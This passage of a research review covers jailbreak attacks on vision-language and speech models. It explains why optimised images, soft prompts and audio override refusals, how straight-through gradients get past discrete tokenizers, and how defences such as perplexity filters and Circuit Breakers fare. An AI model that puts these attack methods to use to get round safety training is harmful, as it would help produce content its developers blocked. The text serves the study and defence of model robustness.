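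Companies often fine-tune a model before deploying it, which offers some protection against ordinary attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, found that images made with plain PGD on an open base model rarely worked on fine-tuned versions of it. They then added random noise to the encoder's weights at every step of the search, to imitate the changes fine-tuning might make. An image that works under all that noise works on a range of similar models, much like an image made using eight closely related models, but the attacker needs only one model to make it.

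The tests covered two sizes of Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned either on 205,000 general examples or on about 3,900 examples meant to improve safety. Fine-tuning changed only the language model in some versions, and the projector, the encoder or everything in others. The attack succeeded more than 86% of the time, including on the versions with extra safety training.

That figure calls for the same caution as UltraBreak's. The attack includes a written instruction to begin with the target phrase, and a reply counted as a success if it contained "Sure, here is" and no refusal phrase. The figure therefore measures how often the model began to comply, not how often it gave a harmful answer. On the toxicity benchmark that Qi and colleagues used, Wang and colleagues found toxic output about half the time.

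Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts, which transferred freely between fine-tuned copies of one Llama model, suggest the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues' images lost most of their effect after two more passes through the training data, so enough further training does seem to help. It is unclear how much further training a company would need, and the amount probably depends on whether the attacker has prepared for it.

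Gupta and colleagues also suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might block representation-space attacks. The first half of their proof implies that this would not stop an attack through pixels, because a permutation that leaves the model's answers unchanged for every input also leaves them unchanged for the adversarial picture. To protect a product built on public weights, a company would have to change how the model responds to such pictures or stop them before they reach it.

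## Why continuous attacks succeed: gradients, dimension and unfamiliar inputs

An attacker who has a model's weights can usually find a working image or soft prompt within a few hundred steps, while a text search such as GCG runs the model hundreds of thousands of times. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the difference. Gradients may let the attacker combine many tiny changes that all push the model's output in the same direction. A continuous input may contain more numbers for the attacker to control. Safety training may also work poorly on images and sound because it consisted mostly of written requests.

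All three explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If gradients are essential, random changes of the same size should have little effect. If dimension matters most, the attacker's control should grow with the number of values they can set. If unfamiliar input is the cause, even a harmless picture with no optimised pattern should weaken refusals.

### Many small changes that add up

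Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the simplest possible model, a linear score $w^\top x$, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of $n$ values by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. If the weights have average size $m$, the score then rises by

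$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the weights have the same size $m$ and each value moves by one level out of 255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528/255 × $m$, or about 590$m$. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \times m$, or about 1.5$m$. The two perturbations look equally faint, but the first has about 388 times the effect of the second.

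To attack a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient where a linear model would use the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε along the gradient's sign, whereas PGD takes many smaller steps. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one step with ε = 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of digits and a deeper network 89.4%. Training the deeper network on randomly perturbed digits still left it with an error rate of 86% to 90% on attacked digits, while training it on attacked digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

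Djanibekov and colleagues confirmed the same prediction for refusals in their audio experiments, where random noise left refusals intact but optimised noise overcame most of them.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that linear classifiers do not always suffer from such attacks. The formula gives the size of the push but not the distance to the boundary between two answers. If pictures of two classes typically differ by 50 levels at every value, in the direction of the weights, their scores are about 29,500$m$ apart, and a push of 590$m$ is too small to change the answer. For a jailbreak, the corresponding distance is how far the model is from complying, and only experiments can show that it is small.

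### Why the same gradient misleads for words

A gradient measures the slope of the loss at the current input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that predictions from the slope become exact only as the change to the input shrinks towards zero. With larger changes, the curvature of the loss may matter more. In their tests on image classifiers, the slope explained most of the damage from changing each pixel value by up to 0.5% of its range, which is slightly more than one colour level (about 0.4%).

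Replacing a token is a much larger jump. Suppose that, on the straight line from the current token's embedding to another token's, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L(s) = -0.5s + 2s^2$$

where $s = 0$ is the current token and $s = 1$ the new one. The slope at the start is −0.5. For a step of 0.004, it predicts a change of −0.002, and the true change is −0.00197. For the full jump, it predicts −0.5, but the loss actually rises by 1.5. An attacker who could move freely would take small steps, measure the slope again after each and stop near $s = 0.125$, where the loss is lowest. There is no token at that point.

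A text attacker also has less choice of direction. A pixel attack can raise or lower each value separately, but a token swap changes every number in the embedding at once, by amounts fixed by the vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. If the other tokens lay in random directions from the current one, the best of them would have a cosine of only about 0.065 with the ideal direction. Even where the slope is accurate, the best swap would then achieve about one-fifteenth of what a free step of the same length could. Real embeddings are not random, so this is a rough estimate, but it shows why gradients help text attacks less even without errors from curvature.

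### Larger inputs and larger gradients

The linear argument seems to imply that a picture with four times as many values is four times as easy to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this, because the weights do not stay the same size as the input grows. Developers usually set a network's starting weights so that a neuron's output has about the same spread however many inputs it has. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the shift becomes

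$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

In the worked case, $m$ would be about 1/388, so the shift of 590$m$ is about 1.5. Doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the number of values but only doubles the shift, to about 3.

They proved this square-root growth for a broad class of untrained networks, regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged photographs of 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar classifiers at each size. The enlarged pictures contained no new information, and accuracy stayed the same. Vulnerability still grew with the square root of the number of input values, which suggests the cause lies in the networks rather than the pictures.

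Training on PGD attacks weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point. A large input therefore makes an ordinarily trained network easier to attack, but adversarial training can reduce the effect. The proofs leave out residual connections, which let a layer add to its input instead of replacing it. Transformers, the networks behind most vision-language models, depend on these connections, so the square-root rule may not hold exactly for them.

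### Fort's scaling law

Language models allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can vary how much input the attacker controls and how much output the attacker tries to dictate. Specifying one of a classifier's 1,000 labels takes only about 10 bits, while specifying one of the $V^t$ possible continuations of $t$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $t \log_2 V$ bits. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed that an attack works as long as the attacker controls enough input relative to the amount of output they want to dictate.

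In each run, Fort gave a model a context of random tokens and picked a random target sequence of $t$ tokens. The attack added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens and adjusted it with 300 gradient steps. It succeeded only if the model's most probable continuation matched the whole target. Fort defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which half of the attacks succeed, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of positions attacked:

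$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant κ is the *attack multiplier*, the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one position. Fort also limited the attacker to changing a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each embedding, or required one perturbation to work for $n$ contexts at once, each with its own target. The law then becomes $t_{\max} = \kappa f a / n$, and 12 combinations tested on one model, Pythia-1.4B, followed it closely.

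To compare models, Fort defined *attack resistance*, written χ, as the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one bit of output. For embeddings of $d$ numbers, each stored in $p$ bits,

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Pythia-1.4B has embeddings of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits per position. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each output token carries about 15.62 bits. With κ = 128.4,

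$$\chi = \frac{2{,}048 \times 16}{128.4 \times 15.62} \approx 16.3$$

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
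| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

The table supports the law less fully than Fort's summary suggests. χ ranges from 15 to 49 across all eight models, while the summary describes it as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and width, yet their multipliers differ by a factor of 1.8, and Pythia-2.8B has a lower multiplier than the narrower Pythia-1.4B. Control grows in proportion to the number of positions attacked within a model, but the differences between models depend on both width and something else, perhaps the training data.

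The attack weakened only slowly with distance. On Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the attacked position and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position could still control about eight tokens, a third of the original number.

### Words and vectors compared bit by bit

Fort ran a text attack on Pythia-70M to test whether the number of bits explains the advantage of vectors over words. Without using gradients, the search went through the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, tried the whole vocabulary at each position and kept the best choice. Forcing one chosen output token half the time took 11.7 input tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. Fort summarised this as a multiplier of 0.12, or about eight input tokens for each output token.

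The vector attack on the same model had a multiplier of 24.2, about 200 times as high. But a position also offers far more bits as a vector than as a token:

$$512 \times 16 = 8{,}192 \text{ bits} \quad \text{against} \quad \log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

Fort's paper gives the number of possible vectors as $2^{2048}$, but it should be $2^{8192}$. An attacker who changes vectors has about 525 times as many bits as one who changes words, and gets about 200 times as much control. Words therefore give more control per bit, with a resistance of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for vectors.

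Fort writes that the two attacks are within a factor of two, but these figures differ by a factor of 2.6. The gap depends on how one averages the three text results. The result for a single output token had the smallest error and the lowest multiplier, 0.085, but it barely affects Fort's average. Weighting the results by precision, as is usual, gives an average of about 0.093 and reduces the gap to a factor of 2.0.

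The count of bits is uncertain because, as Fort notes, a model probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number. If it used only about six, the two resistances would be equal. The comparison therefore can't establish exactly how many words are equivalent to one vector, but it suggests that vectors are powerful mainly because they give the attacker more to control, rather than because the model is unusually sensitive to them.

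### From random strings to refusals

Fort's experiments differ considerably from jailbreaks. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, none was a chat model trained to refuse, and the targets were random strings. The attacker set the embeddings directly, with no perturbation budget, whereas an image has to pass through an encoder and a projector. Fort reports that initial tests with ordinary language gave similar results, but provides no figures.

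If the smallest Llama-2 were as resistant as the Pythia models, one soft token could force it to output roughly 175 to 290 arbitrary tokens. A compliant opening is much shorter and far from arbitrary, since the model already gives it some probability. By this estimate, one soft token is more than enough for a jailbreak, and extra ones should add little.

Later experiments on safety-trained models broadly agree. In the universal attacks of Schwinn and colleagues, increasing the number of vectors from 1 to 20 raised the single-reply success rate somewhat on Llama-2-Chat but lowered it on Vicuna. They did not measure $t_{\max}$, so these results are only indirect evidence about the law.

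Text attacks fit Fort's results less well. At a multiplier of 0.12, a 20-token suffix should control two or three output tokens, but GCG made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in most searches. GCG is a better search method than Fort's, and meaningful strings are probably easier to elicit than random ones. Fort's figures for text are therefore a poor guide to how much text a jailbreak needs.

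### Inputs that safety training rarely covered

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that it receives as word embeddings. Soft tokens from a picture mostly lie elsewhere in the same space, so the model may not apply what it learned. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for signs of this inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took harmful and harmless requests that came with a relevant picture and made a text version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. They recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model replies.

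A simple linear classifier distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy on the text versions, but only about 65% on the versions with pictures. When Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on the text versions and tested it on the versions with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as safe.

The safety direction $s$ is the average vector for harmless text minus the average for harmful text, and $m$ is the shift in the vector when a picture replaces its caption. The average shift had a cosine above 0.7 with the safety direction for harmful requests that the model answered, but below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank pictures also moved the vector towards the safe side.

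Their defence subtracts the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

$$\hat{x} = x - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the success rate of one set of requests written as text in images from 62% to 9%. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures a similar shift along a direction that controls refusal.

These results are weaker evidence against pictures in general than they appear. A caption may state a harmful subject that the model would have missed in the picture, so the comparison mixes the effect of soft tokens with the effect of making the harm explicit. On a larger benchmark, three of the five models that Zou and colleagues tested complied less often on average with generated pictures of the harmful subject than with text. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate, for example, fell from 49% with text to 45% with pictures. Only pictures that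 contained written words raised the rate sharply for all five models.

### A blank picture can also make a model stricter

An image with no content avoids the problem of captions. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, which gave 22 settings.

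They separated a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, the *refusal threshold* is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A lower value means more refusals overall. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% and 20.9% of the two sets without a picture, which gives a threshold of about 0.25. With the blank picture it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, and the threshold rose to about 1.10.

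The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in some of the settings.

| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank picture | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 92.5 |
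| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 77.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 | 27.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Mixed" version | 56.8 | 71.9 | 87.2 | 95.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 29.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 23.8 |

In its simple form, the unfamiliar-input explanation predicts that models become looser in every setting, and the ten settings where they became stricter contradict it. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5, which share a design but differ in training, moved in opposite directions, as did the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. With the same weights, InternVL3.5-8B became looser with its reasoning mode off and slightly stricter with it on. Soft tokens evidently disturb the decision to refuse, but the direction depends on the model's training and on how it is running. Zhang and colleagues do not know what determines the direction.

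The picture's content made little difference in most settings. Across the 22 settings, the shift produced by a photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift produced by the blank picture. Neutral text with as many tokens as the picture did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could make that comparison. In the other four, the added length may explain the shift just as well as the picture does.

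### Where the picture acts

In most of these tests, the picture came after the written request. Each position in these models can use information only from earlier positions, so the picture could not have changed how the model processed the words of the request. It must have affected the model later, as it prepared or wrote its reply.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by preventing later positions from using the picture's soft tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the blank picture had raised the number of harmless requests refused from 46 to 82 out of 100, and blocking its tokens lowered it to 55. In MiMo-VL-7B, the picture had cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 94% to 68%, and blocking its tokens raised it to 96%.

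They also reproduced the effect without a picture. They averaged the change that the blank picture makes to one vector inside Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct at the last position of the prompt, then added that average to requests without a picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100. Subtracting it from requests with the picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect in either case.

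The random vector is an important control because any large disturbance might change a model's answers. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (2026) applies the same control to five directions that defences might remove. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the direction mattered, and changing a single vector reproduced about half of the picture's effect. This test used only one model and harmless requests.

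### A safety mechanism that reads text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, concluded that refusal depends mainly on the written request, which seems to conflict with the blank-picture results. Five of their ten models refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests whatever picture came with them. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. A model that already refuses nearly everything has little room to become stricter, and clearly harmful requests may be too far from the refusal threshold for a small shift to change the outcome. Li and colleagues also found that a blank picture raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-2B from 86% to 96% and lowered that of GLM-4.1V from 79% to 72%.

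In many models, the wording of the request still affects refusals more than adding a blank picture does. Without the picture, Gemma-3-12B refused 77% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, a difference of 72 points. Adding the picture changed each rate by at most 16 points.

Li and colleagues then searched for individual neurons (single numbers inside the network) that cause refusals. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. For text, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. With harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect.

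They also gave the models a neutral instruction to list the steps of whatever activity a picture showed. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time when the picture showed something harmful and 89% of the time when it contained the harmful request in writing. This supports the idea that refusal relies on mechanisms that developed for text, and that pictures trigger refusal more reliably when they contain words the model can read. But a photograph may show a harmful activity less clearly than a sentence describes it, so part of the gap could come from the model failing to understand the picture.

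In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied when attacked models detect harm. In two open vision-language models with safety training, warnings and refusals tended to appear near the end of a reply that had begun by complying. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model detects the danger once its reply has described what was in the picture. The timing does not prove that the picture caused the delay. Harm is easier to detect after an answer has spelled it out, so a text jailbreak could produce the same delay.

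### What optimisation adds to an ordinary picture

A blank picture takes no effort to make and requires no access to the model's weights. In the seven looser settings, adding one lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 4 to 32.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the resulting answers were harmful, so these figures are upper limits on what an attacker gains. They recommend using the blank picture as a baseline for any attack that adds an image.

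Several of the main experiments already include a similar baseline. In Bailey and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, for example, an optimised image produced far more jailbreaks than an ordinary one. Both images gave the language model unfamiliar soft tokens, so the difference came from the pattern produced by gradient-based optimisation and not from unfamiliarity alone.

Jailbreaks don't require unfamiliar vectors either, because GCG's suffixes use only real tokens, although in strange sequences. But unfamiliar vectors can sometimes be enough. Yuan and colleagues weakened Llama-2-Chat's refusals by shifting one number in each word's embedding, without gradients or many adjustable values.

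## Does turning images and sound into discrete tokens help?

If attacks succeed because pictures reach the language model as real numbers, a model that turns pictures into tokens from a fixed list should be harder to attack. An attacker can still adjust the pixels gradually, but the language model receives only discrete tokens, as it does with text. Meta's open Chameleon models work this way. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (October 2024), Rando, Korevaar and colleagues tested how well this design resists image attacks.

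### Vector quantisation

Most image tokenizers use vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest one on a fixed list. In Chameleon, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each.
2. The software compares each vector with a codebook, a list of vectors fixed during training, and finds the nearest entry.
3. The number of that entry becomes the token.
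4. The language model looks up the token's embedding, which has 4,096 numbers, just as it would for a word.

If $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$ and $e_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook, the token is

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert$$

Suppose each vector had only one number and the codebook had two entries, 0 and 1. Values of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.49 would all become 0, and any value above 0.5 would become 1. The output is constant on either side of the jump at 0.5, so its derivative there is zero. Backpropagation computes a pixel's gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all the stages between the pixel and the reply. One of these is now zero, so the product is zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the pixel.

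Quantisation could therefore protect a model in two ways. It hides the gradient, which makes it harder to find an adversarial image that works but doesn't make the model itself more robust. It also removes any perturbation too small to push a vector across a boundary, which would make the model more robust.

### Replacing the missing gradient

Developers face the same problem when they train a tokenizer, because training the encoder also requires gradients. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The software uses the real codebook entry when it runs the model, but computes the gradient as if quantisation had left the vector unchanged:

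$$\frac{\partial e_{q_i}}{\partial h_i} \approx I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The resulting gradient is wrong in detail but often useful. If the loss would fall as the codebook entry moved in some direction, pushing the encoder's vector that way will eventually carry it to an entry that lies further along.

An attacker can use the same trick. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the general point in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Rando and colleagues summarise the work as showing that even a rough approximation of quantisation gave gradients good enough to guide attacks on image classifiers. If a gradient attack on a quantised model fails, the model may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that uses a substitute for the gradient.

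### Two stand-ins for Chameleon's tokenizer

Rando and colleagues replaced the quantisation step with a small two-layer network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. They trained two versions on public images because Chameleon's training data is private. The embedding version converts each of the encoder's vectors directly into the 4,096 numbers that the language model takes as input. The one-hot version assigns a probability to each of 16,384 tokens and gives the language model the probability-weighted average of their embeddings.

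The one-hot version learned its task so well that it gave almost all the probability to the correct token, which left hardly any gradient towards the others. The researchers fixed this by dividing the network's scores by a number called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 12 and 0, the second has a probability of about 0.000006. At a temperature of 6, the scores become 2 and 0, and the second token's probability rises to 0.12.

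The researchers attacked the seven-billion-parameter Chameleon with 80 harmful requests, making a separate image for each. Every search started from an ordinary picture and ran for 500 steps, with no limit on how much the picture could change. The goal was to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. An automatic judge classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Without an attack, 2.5% of the requests produced unsafe replies. For comparison, the researchers also ran the text attack GCG with 20 added tokens. The table gives success rates as percentages.

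| Attack | With the stand-in | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding version | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Image, one-hot version | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| GCG text | not needed | 63.8 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text, but this is true only with the stand-in in place. Even then the advantage is small, with the two kinds of image succeeding on 57 and 56 of 80 requests and text on 51. To keep the stand-in, an attacker has to run a modified copy of the model, which then no longer receives discrete tokens. An image sent to an unmodified Chameleon goes through the real tokenizer, and in that setting the text attack did better than either kind of image.

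The embedding version probably failed because it can produce vectors that lie between the embeddings of real tokens, so the search found vectors that worked but matched no token. Soft prompts similarly stop working when an attacker replaces them with the nearest words. The one-hot version builds its vectors from real embeddings, so more of its images still worked after quantisation.

The 47.5% success rate could understate or overstate the risk. The search measured its loss through the stand-in, whereas GCG tests real tokens at every step. An image attack that did the same might succeed more often. But success with the real tokenizer also depended heavily on the temperature. It was 36.0% at a temperature of 4, 47.5% at 6 and 7.8% at 8. The researchers chose 6 because it worked best, and the main results repeat the figures from that comparison, so they may somewhat overstate how well the attack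 works.

The wording of the target mattered even more. When the target was only "Sure", the success rate with the stand-in fell to 18.8% for the embedding version and 13.8% for the one-hot version.

### The cost of images and text

Rando and colleagues also state that the image attack needs a third of the computation of GCG. Both took about 100 steps to succeed. An image step runs the model forward and backward once over 1,024 image tokens, and the researchers assume that the backward pass costs three times as much as the forward one. A GCG step runs the model forward 512 times over 20 tokens, plus one backward pass. Their totals, in units of one token processed forward, are

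$$\text{image: } 100{,}000 + 3 \times 100{,}000 = 400{,}000$$

$$\text{GCG: } 1{,}000{,}000 + 3 \times 20{,}000 = 1{,}060{,}000$$

The ratio is 2.65, not 3. The figure of 20,000 also looks ten times too high, because 100 backward passes over 20 tokens make 2,000. Correcting it lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

However, the calculation leaves out the request and the target phrase, which the model also has to process. GCG repeats that work for each of its 512 candidates. If the request and target add 40 tokens, GCG needs about seven times as much computation as the image attack. Optimising an image therefore still took less computation than optimising text, even on a model with discrete image tokens, at least when the attacker used a stand-in.

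### Defences that read tokens

Discrete tokens let a defender treat pictures like text. One common filter rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns their tokens low probability. GCG's gibberish raises a prompt's perplexity. Because Chameleon also predicts image tokens, Rando and colleagues could measure the perplexity of pictures too. The adversarial images had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary ones, so the filter would miss them.

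A defence called Circuit Breakers did much better. It retrains the model to disrupt its internal vectors when they resemble those that lead to harmful text. Rando and colleagues trained the defence on text alone, then made new attacks against the defended model. The one-hot images succeeded on none of the 80 requests, the embedding images on three (3.8%), and GCG on eight (10.0%). One request (1.3%) succeeded without an attack, so the best image attack added only two.

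This is evidence that safety training on text can protect other inputs. A defence that acts on internal vectors may carry over because text and pictures both pass through the later layers before the model can write a harmful reply. The result is weaker evidence of protection against determined attackers, because the images were optimised for the ordinary objective, which takes no account of the defence, and the text attacks of Nasr and colleagues later defeated Circuit Breakers completely. The defended Chameleon also often produced gibberish, and the researchers discarded replies with more than 15 special characters so that the judge wouldn't count them as successful attacks.

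### Small perturbations change most of the tokens

Quantisation could still make a model more robust if it removed small perturbations. In February 2026, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested this on several recent tokenizers. Their simplest attack pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values:

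$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $T$ the number of tokens. The formula does not include the codebook, so the attack avoids the missing gradient, and it needs no access to the language model. On image classification, it often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole system.

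The researchers also attacked complete systems, using a straight-through estimator to get past the quantisation. FuseLIP, which uses the TiTok tokenizer, classifies pictures and matches them with other pictures or text. UniTok is a tokenizer that can also classify pictures, and UniTok-MLLM connects it to a Llama-2 language model to answer questions. The table gives average accuracy (%) for the standard tokenizers and for versions fine-tuned on pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255.

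| System | Tokenizer | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP | Standard | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| FuseLIP | Fine-tuned | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| UniTok, classification | Standard | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, classification | Fine-tuned | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| UniTok-MLLM, questions | Standard | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| UniTok-MLLM, questions | Fine-tuned | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

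A change of two colour levels out of 255 was enough to ruin all three standard systems. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then counted the tokens their encoder attack changed in two versions of FuseLIP, which represent each picture with 128 tokens. Even when the attack failed to change the system's answer, it changed an average of 125 or 126 tokens. Quantisation therefore removed almost none of the perturbation. The answer could stay the same because a new token may mean nearly the same as the one it replaced.

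The fine-tuning trains the encoder to give a perturbed picture nearly the same vectors as the original, and leaves the codebook and the rest of the system unchanged. Quantisation can then help keep most tokens the same under attack, because vectors that stay close enough to their original positions produce exactly the same tokens. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by five to eight percentage points. Training FuseLIP with larger perturbations of 16/255 lowered it by almost 14 points and raised accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 only slightly further, to 40.6%.

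These tests measure whether a system still recognises what a picture shows, so their accuracy figures are not jailbreak rates. In the test closest to a jailbreak, images altered within ε = 4/255 made UniTok-MLLM write captions chosen by the attacker, such as an insult or an instruction to transfer money to a bank account. The same attack failed on the version with the fine-tuned tokenizer. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues show only a few examples, and the attack did not have to overcome a refusal. A malicious user could also alter images more than the tests allowed.

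The captions show that an attack can control a language model's exact words through discrete image tokens. This makes it less likely that Chameleon's real tokenizer firmly limits what image attacks can do.

### Discrete and continuous speech

Speech models allow a rougher comparison, because some use discrete tokens and others use continuous inputs. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) notes that continuous inputs keep more detail, such as tone of voice, but give sound more ways to affect meaning. SpeechGPT, a discrete model, assigns each short stretch of sound to the nearest cluster centre in its codebook.

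Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, got past this step by splitting the attack into two stages. They first search for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the model comply. They then adjust the sound until each stretch is close to the centre for its target token and away from the other centres. The second stage doesn't need a gradient through the choice of token. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) similarly adds tokens to a spoken request, improves them with a greedy search and then reconstructs the sound.

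Kang and colleagues used their attack on SpeechGPT and on continuous models, skipping the token stage for models that didn't need it. Peng and colleagues later repeated the attack with their own set of requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which a language model judged the reply harmful.

| Model | Input | Kang, plain speech | Kang, optimised | Peng, plain speech | Peng, optimised |
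|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 5.3 | 60.3 | 20.7 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 1.5 | 88.4 | 7.3 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 52.3 | 75.1 | 58.9 | 88.2 |

SpeechGPT was the hardest model to attack in both studies, which is consistent with discrete tokens helping modestly. But it is the only model in the table that uses them, and it also differs from the others in its language model and training. Kang and colleagues attribute its resistance to extensive training on user conversations and do not credit its tokens.

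Peng and colleagues make a stronger case for discrete tokens, arguing that these tokens help a model apply its text safety training to speech. Their example is GLM-4-Voice, which turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into one token. It complied with 18.7% of harmful requests in writing and 19.5% in speech, while LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% and 58.9%. But Qwen2-Audio, a continuous model, had an even smaller gap, with 6.9% and 7.3%. Another table in the same paper gives GLM-4-Voice's rate for speech as 26.4%, which would make its gap much wider. Training on mixed speech and text may explain these results better than the choice of tokens.

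Discrete speech models had no consistent advantage against attacks that don't use gradients. When Peng and colleagues made simple edits, such as changes in pitch, speed and background noise, the attacks succeeded on 61% to 91% of requests to the three discrete models and 12% to 98% of requests to the seven open continuous ones. When another language model reworded the requests, the attacks succeeded on 83% to almost 100% of those sent to the discrete models.

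Chen and colleagues attacked discrete models only by transfer, because their method needs exact gradients. They made altered recordings using continuous models and tried each one on the target model ten times. Depending on the source model, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 9% to 21% of requests on SpeechGPT and 15% to 37% on ICHIGO, another discrete model. On the continuous Qwen2-Audio, the figure was at most 4%. So discrete tokens did not stop recordings made for other models from working.

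### Tokens and ordinary noise

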